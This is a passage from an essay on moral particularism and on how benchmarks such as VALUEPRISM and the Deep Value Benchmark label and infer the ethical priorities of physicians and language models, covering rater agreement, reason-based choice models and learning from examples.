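Ross's followers can reply to Dancy that a prima facie duty only contributes to the verdict, so cases in which telling the truth is wrong are no evidence against a duty of fidelity. The two sides still disagree about whether there is any reason to tell the truth when the Gestapo agent asks. If the duty were merely outweighed, we should feel some compunction about lying, but nobody feels that they owe the agent an apology. Ross could explain this too, since a person answering under threat has arguably not made the implicit promise on which he based the duty to tell the truth. But this explanation adds a condition under which the duty arises, and a holist would call that condition an enabler.

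Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and other generalists argue more broadly that apparent reversals disappear once someone states the reason in full. On their view, the reason to withhold blood is that the patient refused it in a considered decision, understanding the danger. The confused patient also refused, but he made no such decision, so his case doesn't show the same reason counting differently.

Fully stated reasons can become very long. If a reason includes every fact that helps it count, it will seldom occur twice, and nobody could learn it from one case and apply it in another. Some of the dispute between Crisp and Dancy seems to be only about classification. Crisp counts the conditions as part of the reason and Dancy counts them as separate from it, but both agree that the bare fact of a refusal is not enough, so a test designer has to record the conditions either way.

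Generalists also argue from the fact that people can learn morality. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out that after enough examples people can apply words like "right" to cases they have never met. They conclude that people must have picked up some pattern, because otherwise nothing would separate right acts from wrong ones. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism but argue that a wise person could handle new situations reliably only if a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways.

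Furlan answers that a pattern can be real without being exact. Nearly all crows are black, but no definition of a crow guarantees that the next one will be. Other critics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that even wise people are as reliable in entirely new circumstances as McKeever and Ridge suppose. The argument from learning seems to refute the idea that people can learn nothing about new cases from past ones. But it doesn't show that anyone can write the pattern down, much less that the pattern fits the categories of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. People recognize ungrammatical sentences long before they can state a rule of grammar, and linguists who state the rules often find categories that no speaker had in mind.

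Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, gives a sympathetic account of what draws people to particularism, then rejects the view as both wrong and bad. The second charge concerns trust, because people need to know what others will do, and shared principles seem an efficient way to find out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* quotes Dancy's reply that people can rely on one another to do what is right without principles, much as they rely on one another to act sensibly without principles of sensible behavior. That is true among people who know each other well, but it is less reassuring to a patient deciding whether to carry a card that a stranger will read.

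Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, raises a problem for using reasons as the basic unit. Particularists deny that there is a finite account of when a fact becomes a reason or of how reasons combine into a verdict. They explain a reason as something that "counts in favor" of an act. Berker argues that if there is no finite account of how reasons combine, this phrase has no clear meaning, because nothing general connects what counts in favor of an act with whether the act is right. Particularists could accept that there is such an account, but Berker thinks this would commit them to many exceptionless principles. The designers of a test based on reasons therefore need at least a rough account of how reasons combine, which is easier to supply in a formal model.

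### Which facts matter, and how bundles of them rank

Franz Dietrich and Christian List provide such a model. They represent a moral theory by two components. The first, N, assigns to each context K the set of properties that matter there, N(K). The second is a weighing relation, written ⊵, which ranks whole sets of properties instead of single ones. To assess an option x, the model takes all the properties P(x, K) that the option has in that context and keeps only those that matter:

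N(x, K) = P(x, K) ∩ N(K)

An option is permissible if its set ranks at least as high as the set of every available alternative:

N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available y

Dietrich and List (2017) illustrate the need for this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and the small are left, the guest may take only the small one. No fixed ranking of the pieces fits both cases, because medium and small rank equally in the first and small ranks higher in the second. The model accounts for both with one property, being the biggest piece on offer, which the medium piece has only when the big one is gone.

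The weighing relation can also represent holism. Dietrich and List call a theory atomistic if adding the same further properties to two sets never changes their order:

S ⊵ S′ if and only if S ∪ T ⊵ S′ ∪ T

A theory that breaks this condition is holistic. Let S contain "does what the patient said", S′ contain "prevents his death", and T contain "he spoke under threat". A hospital committee may rank S above S′ but S′ ∪ T above S ∪ T, because the threat removes most of the reason to do what he said. Additive weights rule out this reversal, because the threat is present under both options and would add the same number to each.

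A list of principles with fixed weights is a special case of the general model, in which the same properties matter in every context and their weights add up. The general model also covers properties that matter only in some contexts, properties that depend on what other options are available, and facts that favor neither of two options by themselves but reverse their order. It also represents the reasons for a verdict separately from the verdict, so it can distinguish two theories that permit exactly the same acts for different reasons.

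Dietrich and List first developed the approach for ordinary preferences. In an example from *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), a person considers whether health care is available to everyone and whether it is cheap for them personally. The person ranks having both above universal care alone, universal care alone above cheap care alone, and cheap care alone above neither. If both facts motivate them, they prefer expensive care for everyone to cheap care that leaves others out. If only the cost to themselves motivates them, they prefer the opposite. Their ranking is the same in both cases, but they are responding to different facts. A test that labeled the first choice "justice" would record a change of values, although the person may only have stopped thinking about other people's access.

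This separation also allows predictions. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* presents the model as a way to predict choices in unobserved contexts, because familiar properties can recur in new combinations. This is the same task as value generalization, except that the model uses bundles of facts instead of the Deep Value Benchmark's named principles.

The model does not settle the argument between Dancy and the generalists, because it leaves open whether anyone could write both components down in a page. It also needs limits on what counts as a property. If "being this option in this context" is allowed, the model can reproduce any set of verdicts without explaining them. Schwarz makes a related objection. If a café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones, then "comes in a red cup" predicts a coffee drinker's choices as well as "tastes of coffee" does, although the color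 is no reason for the choice. The designer therefore can't work out from choices alone which facts to put in the model.

### A reason label for the transfusion case

Each side of these disputes adds something to the label. Holism is the reason for including conditions, since the fact alone does not determine a direction. Kagan's argument is the reason for leaving out a fixed weight. A reason label therefore contains a fact, the option it counts for or against, and the conditions under which it counts that way. For the conscious patient, it might read as follows:

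| Part of the label | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | The patient has refused donor blood |
| Direction | Against transfusing |
| Conditions | He is a competent adult; he understands that he will probably die without it; the decision is his own and not the result of threats or pressure; nothing suggests that he has changed his mind; the life at risk is his |

A principle label would have been just "autonomy". The label here also lists the conditions that must hold for the refusal to count, so another person can check it against a new case. The confused patient doesn't meet the first two conditions, and the mother who refuses blood for her four-year-old doesn't meet the last one. Whether the pregnant patient meets the last condition depends on whether the fetus counts as a second life at risk, and the label at least shows that this is where the hospital committee's members disagreed.

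The ten-year-old card is harder to classify because the team can't tell whether its owner has had a change of mind. The label's designer has to decide whether such doubt cancels the reason or only weakens it. If it only weakens the reason, the condition about a change of mind belongs among the attenuators. The designer also has to write a second label for the fact that the patient will die without blood, and rank the two facts against each other.

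## Whether raters agree on principle labels and whether rankings hold across cases

Principle labels should save a designer most of the work that reason labels require, because a rater only has to recognize a principle such as autonomy or justice in an option. But they save this work only if different raters recognize the same principles in the same options. Many tests also report that a model or a person ranks one principle above another, which is useful only if the ranking holds in cases outside the test.

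### How VALUEPRISM infers priorities from choices

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Payal Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM, an instrument with 50 clinical dilemmas, each offering two options that a doctor could defend. Tags mark whether each option promotes, violates or is neutral toward each of the four principles of medical ethics, which gives eight tags per case and 400 in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and the tags. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts and rejected 60, some because the conflict did not map clearly onto the four principles. The remaining 50 should therefore be easier to label than clinical dilemmas in general.

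Chandak and colleagues showed the cases, without the tags, to 25 US physicians and 12 language models. Each physician answered once and each model ten times. To infer priorities from the answers, the researchers count "promotes" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1. For each principle, they subtract one option's number from the other's to get a difference Δ between −2 and 2. They then find the four weights w that best fit a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases:

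ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Because the raw weights are hard to compare, the researchers convert them into shares π that sum to 100%:

π_v = exp(w_v / 0.262) / Σ exp(w_u / 0.262)

They chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

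In one case, doctors must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. According to the tags, the hold promotes beneficence and non-maleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that releasing the patient has the opposite tag on every principle. The differences are then +2 for beneficence and non-maleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice, and the formula becomes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2·(w_B + w_N − w_A − w_J)

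Since the four differences sum to zero, only the gaps between the weights matter, and autonomy's weight can serve as the zero point. Working back from the published shares gives these predictions:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | Predicted chance of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians together, share | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | |
| Physicians together, weight | 0 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.32 | 46% |
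| GPT-5.2, share | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | |
| GPT-5.2, weight | 0 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 76% |

The shares make differences in behavior look larger than they are. The physicians' share for autonomy is more than three times their share for justice, but the formula predicts that they would choose an option that only promoted autonomy over one that only promoted justice just 58% of the time.

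The formula also gives each principle the same weight in every case, which is the assumption behind what Kagan calls the additive fallacy. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how priorities change with clinical context, so the weights are best read as averages over these 50 cases.

### What happened when physicians tagged the cases again

Eight physicians then retagged the cases without seeing the original tags or one another's. All eight had helped build or approve the benchmark, which should have made agreement more likely. Forty-three cases had two taggers each, and the other seven had three. On average, a pair of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time.

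Raw agreement can mislead because raters sometimes agree by luck. If nine tags in ten were "neutral", two people tagging at random in those proportions would agree about 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that raters showed, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here treats "promotes" against "violates" as a bigger disagreement than either against "neutral". The physicians' alpha was 0.527, so they disagreed a little less than half as much as they would have by chance. Researchers who rely on human labeling commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and accept about 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

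In 83% of the disagreements, one physician tagged an option "neutral" on a principle and another did not. In the other 17%, one chose "promotes" and another "violates". This is partly reassuring, because the physicians seldom held opposite views of what respecting autonomy or avoiding harm would mean. They usually disagreed about whether a principle was at stake. In VALUEPRISM, an option violates justice if it produces or reinforces an unfair allocation of benefits, risks or resources. One rater might think that confining a psychiatric patient does this, because society locks up people with mental illness for risks it tolerates in others, while another might see no question of allocation in a decision about one patient.

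Under the second rater's labels, justice is "neutral" for both options, so picking the hold no longer counts as a choice against justice. A model that picks it may therefore get a higher estimated weight for justice.

Chandak and colleagues measured such effects by recalculating every profile from the new tags while keeping the models' choices fixed. The principle with the largest share stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only 2.

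The recalculation was also conservative. The researchers replaced an original tag only when most of the new raters, or both if there were only two, agreed on a different one. They replaced 38 of the 400 tags. Another 142 tags stayed the same because the new raters had no majority. Replacing the 38 was enough to give half of the models a new top principle.

Rankings can also change when the tags stay the same but a few choices differ. In July 2026, the researchers ran the same cases on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. Beneficence still ranked first, with about two thirds of the total, but justice fell from second place to last, behind non-maleficence and autonomy.

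### Why tagging is harder than matching

People do much better when someone supplies the labels. Crowdworkers checking the Deep Value Benchmark matched options to named values more than 90% of the time. In VALUEPRISM, a language model tagged sentences from the models' explanations with the four principles, and two reviewers judging whether the displayed tags were justified agreed with each other on 92.7% of the sentences. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 96% consistency among medical experts who reviewed ready-made questions and scoring points on medical ethics. These percentages are not directly comparable with the physicians' 59% because the tasks used different materials, but the gap is large, and the supplied labels are a plausible explanation.

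A person told that one contract-review tool stands for non-maleficence and the other for reparation only has to decide which text fits which label better, and guessing would succeed half the time. A physician tagging a VALUEPRISM case, by contrast, has to decide how much a principle must be affected before it counts as engaged. Nearly every medical decision affects a patient's welfare and uses some resources, so two physicians can see the same effects and disagree about which principles to tag. They also have to consider all four principles, including any that the case's writer did not have in mind. Reviewers who only approve or reject the tags they are shown can overlook a principle that was left out, and VALUEPRISM's reviewers did not check for missing tags.

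Psychologists have found a similar gap with Schwartz's values. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value mattered. Across the 23 values, participants seldom thought of the same examples. Only seven examples in Brazil, seven in the UK and none in India were given by at least half of the people asked about a value. Most Brazilians asked about protecting the environment mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, but hardly any Indians did.

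The researchers then gave examples to new groups in Brazil and the UK, who chose the best match from six values. They counted an example as correctly matched only if significantly more people chose the original value than any other answer. The Brazilian group correctly matched 94 of 138 examples and the British group 110 of 137. So people can often recognize a value in an example that would not have occurred to them. Thinking of examples of a value is the reverse of what the physicians did, but in both tasks people had to make the connection without a short list of answers.

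Even when participants chose from a list of values, those in different countries labeled some acts differently. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of Brazilian participants chose self-discipline and 83% of British participants chose freedom. Hanel and colleagues point out that Schwartz's theory treats these values as conflicting. A benchmark that used this act as an example of freedom would mislabel it for most of the Brazilian participants.

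### Rival ideas of justice under one label

Raters can also agree on a label while meaning different things by it. In the rare-disease study by Zhao and colleagues, all eleven models favored justice, mostly in the form of equal shares. When a case had justice on one side, each model chose that side between 57% and 70% of the time.

"Equal shares" is a loose description of what the models chose. The study's table of definitions describes equality as the question of whether very expensive therapies, at a price such as $2 million a year, are justifiable when they use up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A hospital committee could refuse such a drug because every patient should get a similar amount of care, or because the same money would save more lives elsewhere, which the study classes separately as maximizing overall benefit. The two reasons lead to different decisions when an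 expensive drug is also unusually effective. Splitting justice into four parts improves on a single label, but a model's choice of the "equality" option still does not show which reason it followed.

The ranking may also depend heavily on which cases were selected. No case set justice against non-maleficence, because none of those drafts passed the quality checks, so justice ranked first after being compared only with autonomy and beneficence. Nearly all the cases about justice involved decisions by committees. In the analysis of three GPT models, 324 answers to these cases concerned a decision by a committee, 27 by a medical team and 6 by an individual.

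The principle a model chooses seems to depend heavily on who is making the decision. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the principle chosen had an association of 0.50 with the decision-maker's role and 0.07 with the identity of the model. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but they did not change only the decision-maker within a single case. Committees usually decide about budgets and individuals about their own bodies, so the models may have been responding sensibly to different problems. Either way, the priority they gave to autonomy changed with the situation.

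VALUEPRISM reports different priorities for models using the same four principles. Justice had the largest share for only 3 of its 12 models, and beneficence for 8. The studies share some researchers, and Zhao and colleagues used the VALUEPRISM team's method to check their labels, so differences in the researchers' outlook are unlikely to explain the gap. The studies differed more in their cases than in their model versions. A finding that models prioritize justice seems to describe how they handle scarce resources in rare diseases better than it describes how they rank principles in general.

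### Whether people's rankings predict their judgments

A more direct test is to ask people to rank the principles and then see whether the ranking predicts how they judge cases. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, did this with 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. She added truth-telling and confidentiality to the usual four principles. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the students said which principle mattered more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9.

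Page turned these ratings into weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method from management science. If a student's ratings were perfectly consistent, each one would equal the ratio of two weights:

a_ij = w_i / w_j

To be consistent, someone who rates justice three times as important as autonomy, and autonomy twice as important as beneficence, must rate justice six times as important as beneficence. Real ratings are seldom this consistent, so the method computes a compromise set of weights that sum to 1.

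The students also read four medical scenarios and rated how ethical the action in each one was. One concerned ownership and privacy in fertility treatment, and another a transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses. In a third, a doctor's right to confidentiality conflicted with possible harm to future patients, and in the last, a patient wanted to end their own life. The table gives the average weights and their correlations with the ratings:

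| Principle | Average weight | Fertility treatment | Transfusion | Confidentiality | End of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Justice | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Autonomy | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Confidentiality | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Beneficence | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Truth-telling | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

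None of the 24 correlations was statistically significant. The students clearly put non-maleficence first on average, but the weight a particular student gave to autonomy barely predicted that student's view of the transfusion. Page got the same result when she asked the students whether they would act the same way themselves.

The study has several weaknesses. The participants were students with no patients to treat, and they rated actions without having to choose between them. With 94 people, the study was likely to detect only correlations of about 0.3 or stronger, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. Page also correlated the ratings with one weight at a time. Views about the child's transfusion should depend on how much more a student cares about the child's welfare than about the parents' authority, so the difference between the two weights would have been a fairer predictor.

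The weights were unreliable. The method's inventor recommends an inconsistency score of at most 0.10, where 1 means random answers, and the students averaged 0.32. When Page removed the most inconsistent students, the average weights did not change, but an average can be stable even when the individual weights are mostly noise. The weights also differed from how students ranked the principles directly. Justice and autonomy had equal average weights, but half the students ranked justice in their top two and only 22% ranked autonomy there.

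The students may have had rankings that the method measured badly, or they may have had no settled ranking to measure. Page leans toward a version of the second explanation, suggesting that the details of a situation may "re-weight" the principles. She cites an earlier study of Israeli social workers by Landau and Osmo, which found little agreement on how to rank twelve principles and no consistent use of them from case to case. The social workers changed the importance of a principle according to the facts of the case.

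The data do not quite support Page's conclusion that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly in making decisions. A student could consider autonomy carefully in both scenarios, and give it little weight in the transfusion scenario, where parents decide for a child, and a great deal in the end-of-life scenario, where patients decide for themselves. That student would be using the principle in each case, but a single weight for autonomy would predict neither judgment.

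### What Ross and Schwartz mean by priority

Ross would have expected such a student, since he did not completely rank the duties, and Beauchamp and Childress did not completely rank their principles either. Page's result is therefore consistent with their theories, but it is a problem for anyone who measures how a person or model ranks their principles in some cases and expects the ranking to hold in others.

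Schwartz (2022), by contrast, holds that each person's values form "an ordered system of priorities", and that trade-offs between competing values guide what the person does. He defines values as goals that apply across situations, unlike attitudes toward particular acts. If people's rankings of Schwartz's values predicted nothing about their choices in new situations, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

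The Deep Value Benchmark scores Schwartz's values and Ross's duties in the same way, but only Schwartz's theory supports the benchmark's target. On Schwartz's account, a user's repeated choice of security over universalism is evidence of a lasting priority, so a model has some reason to expect the user to favor security again. On Ross's account, a user's repeated choice of non-maleficence over justice gives the model no such reason, because the next choice depends on how serious the harm and the injustice are.

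People may habitually rank Ross's duties even if the duties have no fixed moral order. Ross described what people ought to do, whereas Schwartz describes what motivates them, so a doctor could still favor autonomy in case after case. A designer who relies on such habits would need evidence that they exist and last, which Ross's theory cannot provide. VALUEPRISM provides a little evidence. Statistical tests found unequal weights for 10 of the 12 models and for the physicians as a group, but for only 11 of the 25 individual physicians. For the other 14, fifty decisions were too few to show that they favored any principle over another.

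### From Schwartz's values to particular acts

The evidence for stable rankings is much better for Schwartz's values than for Ross's duties. Hanel and colleagues summarize surveys in more than 50 countries in which people on average ranked benevolence, universalism and self-direction highest, and power and tradition lowest. Country of origin explained only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals. But a ranking of abstract values predicts a choice only if the person connects the values to the options in the expected way. In an earlier study they describe, Turkish participants valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most of the other countries, people who cared more about equality also cared more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

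In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) tested this connection in an experiment with 1,724 people. They measured each participant's values, then described an option so that it seemed to serve a value, work against it, or do neither. In one scenario, participants considered hiring an immigrant for an IT job. Some read that he had suffered discrimination in the labor market, while others read that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment.

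Among participants who read about the discrimination, each extra point they gave to concern for equality and justice was associated with a 0.46-point more favorable attitude toward hiring him, on a seven-point scale. Among those who read about the accusation, each extra point was associated with a 0.32-point less favorable attitude. The association also reversed direction in a scenario about personal security, where the ride was with either a careful driver or a tired one, and more weakly in one about conformity and a training course.

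Ponizovskiy and colleagues conclude that a value motivates an act only through a belief that the act serves it. The experiment does not isolate beliefs as cleanly as that suggests, because the descriptions also changed the facts. An accusation of harassment is a reason against hiring someone, whatever label a person would put on it. The result is useful to a test designer on either reading, because two people with the same ranking can reasonably make opposite choices if they know or believe different things about an option. A test that infers a change of values from a changed choice must first rule out a change in what the person knows or believes.

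The finding also limits how far Schwartz's theory supports the Deep Value Benchmark. The theory suggests that a user who values security highly will continue to do so, but it does not guarantee that the user will see security in the option the benchmark labels "security". Schwartz says that a value influences action when it is both relevant in the context and important to the person.

### Whether comparisons survive when rankings do not

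Defenders of principle labels can give up individual rankings and still defend comparisons between them. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy can still show who is heavier. Similarly, a doubtful tag affects the profile of every model and physician who answered that case, so the profiles may be comparable even when none is accurate.

VALUEPRISM's results support this reply. Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's profile was from that of the physicians as a group, and found that 8 of the 12 models were within the range of most individual physicians. When they recalculated the profiles with the new tags, the order of the models by distance from the physicians had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original order, which means 59 of the 66 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok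 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro remained furthest from them.

The comparison also has limits. When the researchers replaced a random 30% of the "promotes" and "violates" tags with "neutral", the correlation fell to 0.55. Which models counted as unusual also depended on the statistical method. A different analysis of the same data raised the physicians' share for autonomy from 44% to 56% and made four more models look like probable outliers. The 25 physicians were volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centers in the United States, so a model that resembles them may not resemble doctors elsewhere.

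The stability may also have come from the choices, which the researchers kept fixed when they changed the tags. A model that often recommends something different from the physicians will tend to look distant from them under almost any set of tags. If so, much of the stable result reflects how often a model and a physician pick the same option, which anyone could count without tags. By that count, models agreed with individual physicians in 28% to 76% of the cases.

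The tags are needed to say how a model differs. All four models that VALUEPRISM flagged as outliers gave autonomy a share of 13% or less, compared with the physicians' 44%. This is a useful warning to a hospital, which could follow it up by reading the cases where those models overrode a patient's wishes. It is much less useful for designing a test like the Deep Value Benchmark, where the model has to predict one user's next choice. That choice depends on how the user would weigh the two values in the new case, which a comparison between groups cannot show.

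## Whether examples alone show which value was meant

In the Deep Value Benchmark, models must infer how a user weighs two values from a list of the user's past choices. Any such list fits more than one explanation. Suppose a hospital ethics committee has respected twenty refusals of blood, each from a conscious adult who refused clearly and understood the danger. These decisions fit equally well with a committee that cares about autonomy in general, one that follows a narrower norm covering only clear and current refusals, or one that simply fears lawsuits. But if an unconscious patient carried a ten-year-old card refusing blood, a committee devoted to autonomy might honor it, while one that follows the narrower norm would transfuse.

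Philosophers and psychologists call this problem underdetermination. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) describes how it arises for anyone learning morality. The rules a parent teaches never cover every new situation, so the child has to make assumptions about the rest.

### Why forty examples are no better than five

Take the benchmark's user who always picks the harm-avoiding, formal option over the just, informal one. The user may want to avoid harm, or may like formal language, or may insist on both together. Bayes's rule shows how far a list of choices D should move a model between the hypothesis V, that the user follows the value, and the hypothesis S, that the user follows the style:

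P(V | D) / P(S | D) = [P(V) / P(S)] × [P(D | V) / P(D | S)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the model sees any choices. The other is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the list. Suppose that users pick the wrong option by mistake 5% of the time. Each hypothesis then gives every recorded choice a probability of 0.95, so after n choices the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.95)ⁿ, which is 1 for any n. A model that starts by favoring style 7 to 3 should still favor it 7 to 3 after 5, 20 or 40 examples.

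This would change if the user even once picked a harm-avoiding, informal option over a just, formal one. That choice has a probability of 0.95 under V and 0.05 under S, so the odds in favor of V would rise by a factor of 19, and the probability of V would rise from 30% to about 89%.

The same thing happens if the user cares about both features. Let w_v and w_s be the strengths of the user's preferences for the value and the style. In every past choice, both preferences favor the same option, so the list is evidence only about the sum w_v + w_s. The answer to the test question depends on the difference w_v − w_s. Strengths of 3 and 1 fit the list exactly as well as strengths of 1 and 3, but they lead to opposite answers.

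The benchmark's rates stayed at about 0.30 whatever the length of the list, which fits this account. A model that noticed a pattern in the first few choices and ignored the rest would also produce flat rates, so the result doesn't prove the account. But it does count against a rival explanation, that models often misread the value in an option while reading the style correctly. If a model misread the value in two choices out of 20, the user would seem to have chosen against that value twice. Those two choices would favor style by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, and four misreadings in 40 choices would favor it by about 130,000 to 1. Models that updated in this way would have followed the style much more often after long lists than after short ones.

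The rate measures how often the value seemed the likelier answer, so a rate of 0.30 also doesn't mean that models gave the value a 30% chance. A model that always picks the likelier answer would score 0 on a question where it gave the value a 49% chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest viewing their results as a test of the biases that models acquired in earlier training.

They also have a good reply to the objection that ambiguous evidence fully explains the low scores. They told models to defer to the user's underlying values in any conflict, which in their view removed the ambiguity about the objective, but the rate rose only to 0.33. The instruction did not identify the value, and a surface feature such as frequent updates could be mistaken for one. But most of the surface features are less like values than frequent updates are, and a model that understood the instruction should have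 done better. Equal likelihoods probably explain why the number of examples made no difference, but they don't seem to fully explain the low scores.

### Whether importance makes a value the better prediction

If the examples don't change how likely it is that a value was the one meant, a designer needs some other reason to count that value as the right answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues take their main reason from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, desires to have certain desires. On their account, a deep value is something people want to want when they reflect, whereas a shallow preference is something they happen to want.

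However, Frankfurt's distinction does not help with prediction. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that leads a person to act, which may not be the desire they want to act on. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Theory* describe his example of an unwilling addict, who acts on a desire for the drug while wanting to act on a different desire. A prediction of the addict's next act based on what the addict wants to want would be wrong. A list of past choices shows which desires the user acted on, and the benchmark's question is which option the user would "more likely choose", so both concern the user's will.

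Ashkinaze and colleagues add that people who disagree about deep values tend to think somebody is wrong, whereas nobody is wrong to prefer formal language. That is a reason to take more care over values, but it doesn't help identify which feature this user was following.

Their remaining argument, that deep values become part of a person's identity, is more promising. Identities change slowly, so a concern that is central to someone should still be there at their next choice. But this helps only if that concern produced the earlier choices, which is what the model has to infer. Surface preferences can last too. Ashkinaze and colleagues wanted results that would hold widely, so they based half of each surface feature's ranking on how many AI interactions raters thought the preference would apply to. A preference that applies to many interactions should also recur in later ones.

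The raters' judgments of depth don't settle the question either. The raters were applying a definition they had just read, which likened a shallow preference to wanting blue Skittles over red ones and a deep value to wanting to be just. Nobody asked them whether deep values predict choices better than shallow preferences do. Ashkinaze and colleagues did ask the models how strongly each value predicts someone's preferences about AI agents, but the models were no more likely to follow the values they rated as more predictive.

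A stronger case for the value starts from the fact that an assistant has to act for its user as well as predict them. Let p be the probability that the user was following the value, C_v the cost of ignoring the value if so, and C_s the cost of ignoring the style if the user was following that instead. The assistant does better to follow the value when:

p · C_v > (1 − p) · C_s

With p at 0.3, this holds whenever ignoring the value would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as ignoring the style. Injuring someone is far worse than addressing them too casually, so a good assistant could recommend the harm-avoiding option while correctly predicting that the user would pick the formal one. The value could therefore be a defensible target for a test of recommendations. The test's designers would have to ask for a recommendation instead of a prediction, and write scenarios specific enough to show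 how bad each mistake would be. The benchmark's descriptions of general policies are seldom that specific.

### What a human baseline would add

People's predictions could also serve as a target, but the benchmark's crowdworkers never did the models' task. Those whose task was most similar already knew which value the user preferred and knew nothing about the user's taste in style, so they had no other preference to weigh against that value.

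There is no human baseline to judge models against yet, but a study to provide one would be simple to run. Researchers could show people the same lists and final questions without naming any values. If people followed the value 80% of the time, a model's score of 0.30 would show that it generalizes very differently from them. If people also scored around 0.30, it would be hard to present the value as the natural reading of the examples. Even then, the baseline would only show what people guess about an invented user. To find out which guess is correct, researchers would need real users whose later choices they could check.

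Ashkinaze and colleagues instead compare the models with chance and report that all of them fall below it. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, criticize the same habit in psychology, arguing that researchers should judge a learner's bias against what the evidence supports, not against random answers. The benchmark's evidence leaves the prior odds unchanged, and nobody has measured what those odds should be for real users. A score below 0.5 therefore shows that models lean toward the style, but not that this is a mistake.

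### How people learn rules from a few violations

Psychologists have studied how people generalize from examples of broken rules, and much of this work relies on the size principle. The principle holds that when several hypotheses fit the examples, the narrowest one gains on the others as examples accumulate. If h is a hypothesis and size(h) is the share of possible cases it covers, then the probability of n examples drawn at random from those cases is proportional to:

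P(D | h) ∝ (1 / size(h))ⁿ

May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the exact sequence is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

Children seem to learn words in this way. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. After one example they applied the word to dogs in general, but after three examples, all Dalmatians, they applied it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

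*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) extended the size principle to moral rules. Participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. According to the summary in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people who had seen someone cause a bad outcome applied the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to someone who merely failed to prevent an outcome, unless the examples had included such failures. The size principle favors the narrower rule because cases of causing an outcome are a subset of cases of causing or allowing it.

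However, participants concluded from just one example that a rule covered only acts. The size principle has little effect after a single example, so their prior odds must have helped. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, found that experience can change those odds. They taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome and others three rules against producing one. When both groups then learned a new rule, the first group was more likely to think that it also forbade allowing the outcome. The rules a learner already knows can therefore determine how they interpret the next example. If models are at all similar, their preference for style may reflect their training material more than the benchmark's lists.

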